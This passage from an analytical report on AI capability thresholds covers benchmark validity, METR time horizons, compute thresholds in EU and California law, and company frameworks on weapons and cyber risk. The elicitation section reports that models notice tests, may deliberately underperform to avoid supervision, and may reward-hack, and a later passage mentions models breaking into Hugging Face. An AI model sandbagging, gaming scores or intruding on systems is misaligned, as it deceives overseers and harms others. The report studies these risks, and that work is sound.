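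AI benchmarks often lack this kind of support. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks. They found widespread weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about one in six benchmarks used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty.

The choice of benchmarks can change which of two models ranks higher. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A threshold of 165 would therefore cover only one of the models, and which one would depend on whether the drafter meant general ability or the ability to write software. Composite scores for AGI require more such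 choices.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is a good case for these ideas because METR has tried harder than most to give its score a meaning outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

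METR's current published method starts with about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks while being timed, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the tasks had no valid timings, and for these METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

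METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. In the form METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling, the chance that a model completes a task is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives

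80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

According to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.81. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete about two-thirds of one-hour tasks and just over a quarter of eight-hour tasks. It would put the 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute, but METR does not publish horizons at that level because they would depend too much on modelling choices and on a few faulty tasks.

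Whether GPT-5 "can do two-hour tasks" depends on the success rate the speaker has in mind. A company that wants to replace a contractor may need 99 per cent, while a criminal who can try a hundred times and check the results may need only 5 per cent. A threshold is therefore incomplete if it gives a time horizon without a success rate.

A stated success rate of 50 per cent still leaves open how the successes are spread across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for safety because a model that always succeeds at one dangerous task poses a different risk from one that succeeds half the time at each of several.

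### How uncertain the horizon is

METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the whole study. A computer randomly draws task families from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the recorded horizons form the interval.

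For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at 11 hours 59 minutes, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few tasks left that the model failed, and testers need plenty of those to locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Those few tasks were also the ones for which METR had most often estimated the human completion time instead of measuring it. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

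Suppose a safety framework had required new safeguards at a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours. Opus 4.6 would have crossed that threshold on METR's main estimate. But when METR left out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are publicly available, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, below the threshold. Most of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Both ways of calculating the horizon are reasonable, so an exact cut-off would not have prevented a dispute over whether the model had crossed it.

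METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better than the real one, but its estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few trivial tasks, and fitting those failures made the logistic curve slope more gently, which lengthened the estimated horizon. Removing them allowed a steeper curve. With a ten-hour cut-off, a model could therefore improve and still fall below it. The curve-fitting method can thus violate Lewis's minimum requirement that a better model should get a higher score.

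The growth trend is much more stable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope might change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for.

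### When models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026, METR described its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR drew on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic to reach this judgment, because the test alone could no longer support such a conclusion.

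In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which is hard to avoid because timing several experts on a week-long task takes weeks of skilled work for one data point.

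METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design AI evaluations good enough for METR's own research, and staff judged the results. None was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been rated "clearly below the bar". These ratings form an ordinal scale with a vague cut-off. The tasks are closer to the ability METR cares about, but their results lack some of the precision that made the time horizon popular.

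### Does the time horizon track real ability?

Nguyen and Fithian break construct validity into five questions about measures of this kind. Are the tasks representative of real ones? Do one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well? Does "human time" mean the same thing across tasks, and do the testers measure it accurately? Does human time predict which tasks models fail? Does an increase of a given size mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

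They examined the last two using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Across the whole suite, the time a task takes people is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI. But tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can jump from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. Equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart are therefore not always equal steps in ability, even at software tasks. The relationship may not stay regular for tasks longer than the current ones, so reaching a cut-off of "one month" could take little improvement or a lot.

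The first question, whether the tasks are representative, has drawn the sharpest criticism. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its timings apply to a new hire with no background knowledge of the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, Faisal reports real-work horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion, but only a very large error could account for all of it.

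Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a prediction has failed. This counts against reading "a one-week horizon" as "can do an employee's job for a week", and a threshold that relied on that reading would trigger too early. The benchmarks still measure something real, since models with longer horizons solve harder software problems.

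### The score belongs to a model and its harness

A language model needs software to pass it the task, run its commands and store what it has done. This software, including its tools and memory, is called the harness. Changing the harness can change a score more than switching to a new model does.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system explores unfamiliar game-like environments and must work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests every developer's models with the same standard harness. It also ran OpenAI's models through an adapter that preserves their reasoning from one request to the next. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's September results under both setups, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's November results for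 that model's successor.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, the new model scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the old one. Changing the harness raised the old model's score by 37.2 points. Both models score above a 90 per cent cut-off on the changed harness and well below it on the standard one. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes only the 99.9 per cent figure.

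The right harness depends on the purpose. Holding the harness fixed makes sense for comparing developers, but someone asking whether a model could be dangerous should use the strongest harness available, because users will look for it too. The measured ability can then rise after release, when someone writes better software around an unchanged model. Anyone setting a safety threshold for "the model" therefore has to specify whether it covers harnesses that do not exist yet, and whether the developer must test again when they appear.

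### Drawing out the best performance

Choosing a harness is one part of elicitation. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which it uses to pick a suitable harness and fix failures caused by the set-up, such as a badly formatted command. It then runs the model on the main set, usually six times per task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. Keeping the practice tasks separate prevents the testers from tuning the harness to the tasks they will score.

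Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They also check whether the model used up its allowance. People decide which runs to score again, so even a score that a program calculates depends partly on human judgement.

Elicitation has no natural end, because when a model fails a task, testers may simply not have found the right tools or instructions. An honest success does show that the model can do the task. A test score is therefore closer to a lower limit on ability than to a measurement of it, as the omissions Anthropic found in its own 2024 tests illustrate. Drafters can specify the required effort, for example by setting a budget for testers and computing. This gives observers something to agree on, but the model's true ability may still be higher than the result.

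Better tools do not help if the model deliberately underperforms. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems usually notice when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. This mostly affects tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, and METR warns that capable models may lower their results on capability tests too. A model that recognises a test could underperform to avoid the extra supervision that a high score would bring.

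METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, and is studying how well models can reason about tampering with a test. It is also exploring probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, and simulations so realistic that a model would struggle to tell them from ordinary use. METR does not yet know whether such simulations are feasible. Until one of these methods works, a low score can help rule out a capability only alongside separate evidence that the model was trying.

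## Thresholds set in training compute

Several laws use training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Unlike a test score, this total stays the same if the model underperforms. It has a number, a unit and a formula, so it is a good case for seeing how many disputes precision can remove.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and reads text in small chunks called tokens. For each token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, so the total is approximately

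C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter, but many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If ours used 40 billion per token, the figure would fall to 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

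Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, running for 70 days at 40 per cent of peak, perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

In practice, the two methods rarely give the same estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Suppose one method gives 0.9 × 10^25 and the other gives 1.26 × 10^25. A developer could defend reporting the lower figure,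 which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

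| Law | Line | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower line | 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Indicates that the model is "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, upper line | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which brings duties on testing, incident reports and security |
| California, S.B. 53 | 10^26 | Makes a general-purpose model a "frontier model", with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
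| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Brings duties similar to California's |

The example model is therefore well over the EU's upper line, but would need about four times as much compute to exceed California's.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model counts as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the training-compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission explains that a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing, for instance from benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model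 below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's definition of a frontier model includes a training compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, however capable it is.

The Commission has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. None of the July 2026 amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changes the compute thresholds. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the 10^25 threshold updated because tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed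 to updating it.

### What belongs in the total

An exact limit on compute still requires deciding which computation to count. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), S.B. 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The word "material" is vague. The European Commission tells developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but accepts that a complete list is not feasible.

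In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and its training compute total can depend heavily on whether the practice is counted. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would make the total roughly 500 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the state of the model at the time.

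One proposal would leave out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written, if other developers could reuse the data. The European Commission includes that compute unless the data are publicly accessible, so publishing a data set can lower a model's official compute without changing the model. If the data are not public, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

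In the EU, compute spent on failed experiments does not count if only the developer's staff learned from them. But a developer that builds a new model from an old one's parameters must include the compute spent on the old one, and a developer that merges models must add up their compute. Averaging the parameters of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each therefore produces a model above the EU's upper threshold, even though both original models are below it and the new one may be little better than either.

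Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The annex to the Commission's guidelines excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model may have much of the larger model's ability and still fall below the threshold. But the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards its smaller variants. The main text partly supports this reading, because it treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Readers who agree on how much compute each stage of training used can therefore still disagree about the total that counts towards the threshold.

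When one company fine-tunes another's model, it can be unclear which company the law covers. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is above California's threshold, though neither company reached it alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, which could mean B or both companies.

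The EU has a separate rule for such cases. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, B normally takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original compute. B used 22 per cent, so it does not. But if B could not be expected to know or estimate A's figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25. B is far above that, so it would take on the duties. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 had a simpler rule, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

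People also disagree about whether a model counts if its developer never releases it. Duties under the EU AI Act generally begin when a company places a model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models used only inside a company may still fall under the Act. The question became pressing after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

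Most of these disputes matter only for models near a threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so mistaking 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 rarely changes which ones a model crosses. This is a good answer to concerns about measurement error, but a weaker one for reinforcement learning and distillation, where the choice of what to count can change the total by more than a factor of ten.

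### Whether compute still tracks capability

Even a perfect count of training compute would leave open whether compute is a valid measure of capability (construct validity). Compute predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly did better. Compute predicts average benchmark scores less well once developers have refined a model, and it is unreliable for predicting performance on individual tasks. That unreliability is a problem for safety rules because they are often about one particular ability.

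Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable as methods improve. On a standard test of school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training with about 2 per cent of its original compute. Small models like this still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than larger ones.

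Developers have also shifted computation from training to run time, when the model answers a question. A model may fail to solve a problem in a minute but solve it when given an hour, even though its training compute is the same in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because early rules relied on the initial stage of training, and reinforcement learning and run-time computation have since become more important.

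These changes could justify either lowering or raising the threshold. The EU AI Act's preamble calls for adjustments to reflect better algorithms, which suggests lowering it, since a given ability now takes less compute. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve.

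A threshold that tracks a fixed ability soon differs from one that tracks the largest training runs. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves each year while the largest training runs grow fourfold, close to their pace from 2018 to 2024. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^25 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^24 to track the same ability, or rise to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep its place relative to the largest runs. The second figure is 64 times the first. The choice between them depends on what the law is for, so more accurate measurement can't help lawmakers make it.

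Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute to find models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations of those models to decide which safeguards they need. A threshold used this way can still flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but it only determines which models regulators examine further.

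Compute thresholds have an advantage over capability tests because developers can estimate training compute before they train a model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evaluation results are available only after development, and evidence of real-world impact only after release. Developers need to know before training whether a rule about how to train a model applies to them.

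Using a compute threshold as a filter is defensible only if selection places little burden on developers and regulators have another way to find the models that the filter misses. The EU meets the second condition, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. It only partly meets the first, because developers take on the extra duties before anyone has examined the model. California comes closer to meeting the first, because its law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but its definition excludes capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

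Someone must also check the developer's compute figure. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may decide a rule doesn't apply to them, as many did under an earlier AI rule in New York. Outsiders can often repeat a capability test, but they may need access to a company's computing records to verify training compute.

### Choosing a different measure

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter. They recommend choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A threshold meant to prevent misuse could use tests of the dangerous ability, and one meant to limit widespread disruption could use the number of people or businesses that rely on a model. But it is unclear which tests are trustworthy enough, and developers who let anyone download a model may not know how many people use it. They therefore want lawmakers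 to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

The report also advises against using general measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. S.B. 53, whose findings cite the report, nonetheless combines compute with revenue. The revenue test makes sense if the purpose is to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but less sense if it is to catch every dangerous model.

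Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" relative to other AI systems rather than by compute. They count a general-purpose system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best systems across a wide range of benchmarks. They quote the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

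Such definitions refer to what systems can do, and nobody has to amend a number as AI progresses. But they require a ranking of systems, which can depend on the choice of benchmarks, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Also, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a system a year behind the leader still counts as a frontier system even though its time horizon is about a tenth as long.

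Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in progress could leave very few systems in scope. This problem is clearest under the Forum's wording, where no new model would qualify if none outperformed the models that had been in wide use for 12 months, even if all the new models were dangerous. A developer also can't tell in advance, as it could with a compute threshold, whether a planned model will qualify, because that depends partly on what competitors release.

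A relative definition can also exclude dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on specialised data might have a dangerous ability and still do badly on general benchmarks, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for specific risks. A relative definition can also exclude an older model once better ones are released, even though it can still help someone make a weapon.

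## Thresholds for help with weapons and cyberattacks

A compute figure can't show which dangerous abilities a model has. AI companies' safety frameworks therefore describe those abilities directly, in words rather than numbers. They mainly cover help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks.

### The companies' wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes from its September 2025 framework, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) quote in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

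| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Vaguest words | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon | "significantly help", "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Take the place of a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | "functionally substitute" | The best AI models of 2023 |
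| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Help novices create known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | "highly dangerous" | None |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole attacks, or the finding and exploiting of security flaws | "reasonably hardened targets", "operationally relevant" | None |
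| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or devise new attacks, without a person guiding it | "many", "hardened" | None |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough help with major attacks to add expected harm | "sufficient uplift", "severe scale" | No generative AI |

Anthropic adds notes that narrow some of these words. It gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training, and describes a well-funded team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. It gives hundreds as an example of the "small number" of specialists whom a model might replace. These notes help testers choose whom to recruit for a trial, but none of them defines "significantly".

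Revisions to these thresholds have changed what they cover more than how vague they are. An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. The current one leaves them out and adds the condition about catastrophic damage, but keeps the phrase "significantly help". OpenAI moved nuclear risks to a list of topics for further research, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

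OpenAI defines its cyberattack threshold by what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm the model's help would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. This could happen if a capable model were available only to a few trusted customers. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy described cyber abilities that could pose serious risks but left the exact threshold undecided. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, though the company still tests for such abilities.

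### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's S.B. 53 sets a much lower threshold. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the law defines catastrophic risk as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anterola and colleagues add that serious injuries count towards the 50. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

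Companies deal with the mismatch by keeping separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning of the word and addresses the legal definition elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider who hears that a model poses no catastrophic risk therefore needs to know which document's definition the company is using.

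A definition based on harm also covers few near misses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. That threshold would depend on what a model does, regardless of how much damage results.

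### How the baseline changes the answer

A model's uplift depends on what people would have had without it. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory task 4 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 10 per cent of the time with the best AI of 2023, and 12 per cent of the time with a new model. The new model triples their success rate compared with 2021 and raises it by a fifth compared with 2023. If a competitor already offers an equally good model, the uplift over what is on the market is zero.

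Measuring against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021, shows how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do. A model that crosses a threshold set this way stays across it, even after every rival has caught up. A moving baseline shows how much one more release adds, which matters to a company deciding whether withholding a model would protect anybody. But it also brings back the sorites argument. If each of ten releases makes novices 1.1 times as successful as the previous release did, no single release looks significant, yet together they multiply success by about 2.6.

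OpenAI's framework sets a fixed baseline for its biology threshold, but OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI can therefore agree that a model is over the threshold but apply looser requirements to it.

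The size of an increase also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference, and none of the wordings above specifies which to use. A rise from 4 to 12 per cent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent are both threefold, but the first adds 80 successes per 1,000 attempts and the second adds two.

### What uplift trials have found

Researchers measure uplift in randomized trials, with a control group that works without the AI model. Anthropic's trials with experts reportedly gave uplift ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. On those figures, the newer model was 1.5 per cent below the threshold of 2.

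Neither reported ratio came with a confidence interval, and with few participants the interval could be wide. For example, if the control group averaged 30 points out of 100 and the AI group 59, with standard errors of 4 and 5 points, the ratio would be 1.97, but its 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. Although the cut-off of 2 is exact, such a trial couldn't show whether the true ratio is above or below it.

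The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If people without AI average 60 points out of 100, even a perfect score in the AI group gives a ratio of only 1.67, so no model could reach a threshold of 2. An easy task or a skilled control group can therefore keep a model below the threshold however helpful it is.

A trial in February 2026 came closer to the situation the thresholds describe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about novices than a written test, and it is compatible with the expert trials, which tested different people on different work.

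A model may give significant help even when a trial finds no significant difference, because the word has two meanings. Statisticians call a result significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, whereas a safety framework uses the word for help that is large enough to matter. In a trial with two groups of 76 people and 8 successes in the control group, the AI group would need 17 successes for a standard test to find a significant difference. A model that doubled the number of successes to 16 would fall short, though most people would call a doubling important. A large enough trial can also find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

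The trial has also aged. Its participants used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle whether the models of late 2026 cross a threshold.

### Safeguards before the answer is known

Companies often have to decide before such evidence exists. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its lighter safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to use stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model lacked the ability. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold.

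OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new coding model, describes three kinds of test: security puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in simulated networks. OpenAI considered success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Every earlier model had failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated operations, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

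Those results removed OpenAI's reason for saying that the model was below High, but they did not show that it had reached High. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests did not cover the "reasonably hardened" targets in the threshold. The model also passed an operation if it succeeded once in 16 tries. The security company Irregular ran a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had the capability.

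Caution is sensible when overestimating a model's abilities leads to some unnecessary filters but underestimating them could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI applies this caution to its biology scores by counting a model's refusals as correct answers when it decides about thresholds, since a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could get at.

Precaution is more disruptive at the Critical level, where the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI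 also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Other development could continue under the new controls. The requirement to halt is clear, but OpenAI decides when the safeguards it has specified are adequate to resume.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 Thinking, had reached only High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

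Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known weapons, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for help with new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that testing would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

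Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan reports that both sides accepted that the company was treating the model as High for cyber risk, but they disagreed about what that classification required. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place the framework's safeguards against misalignment, which are meant for cases where the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages work. If so, the company might also have violated S.B. 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

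OpenAI replied that the model did not need those safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

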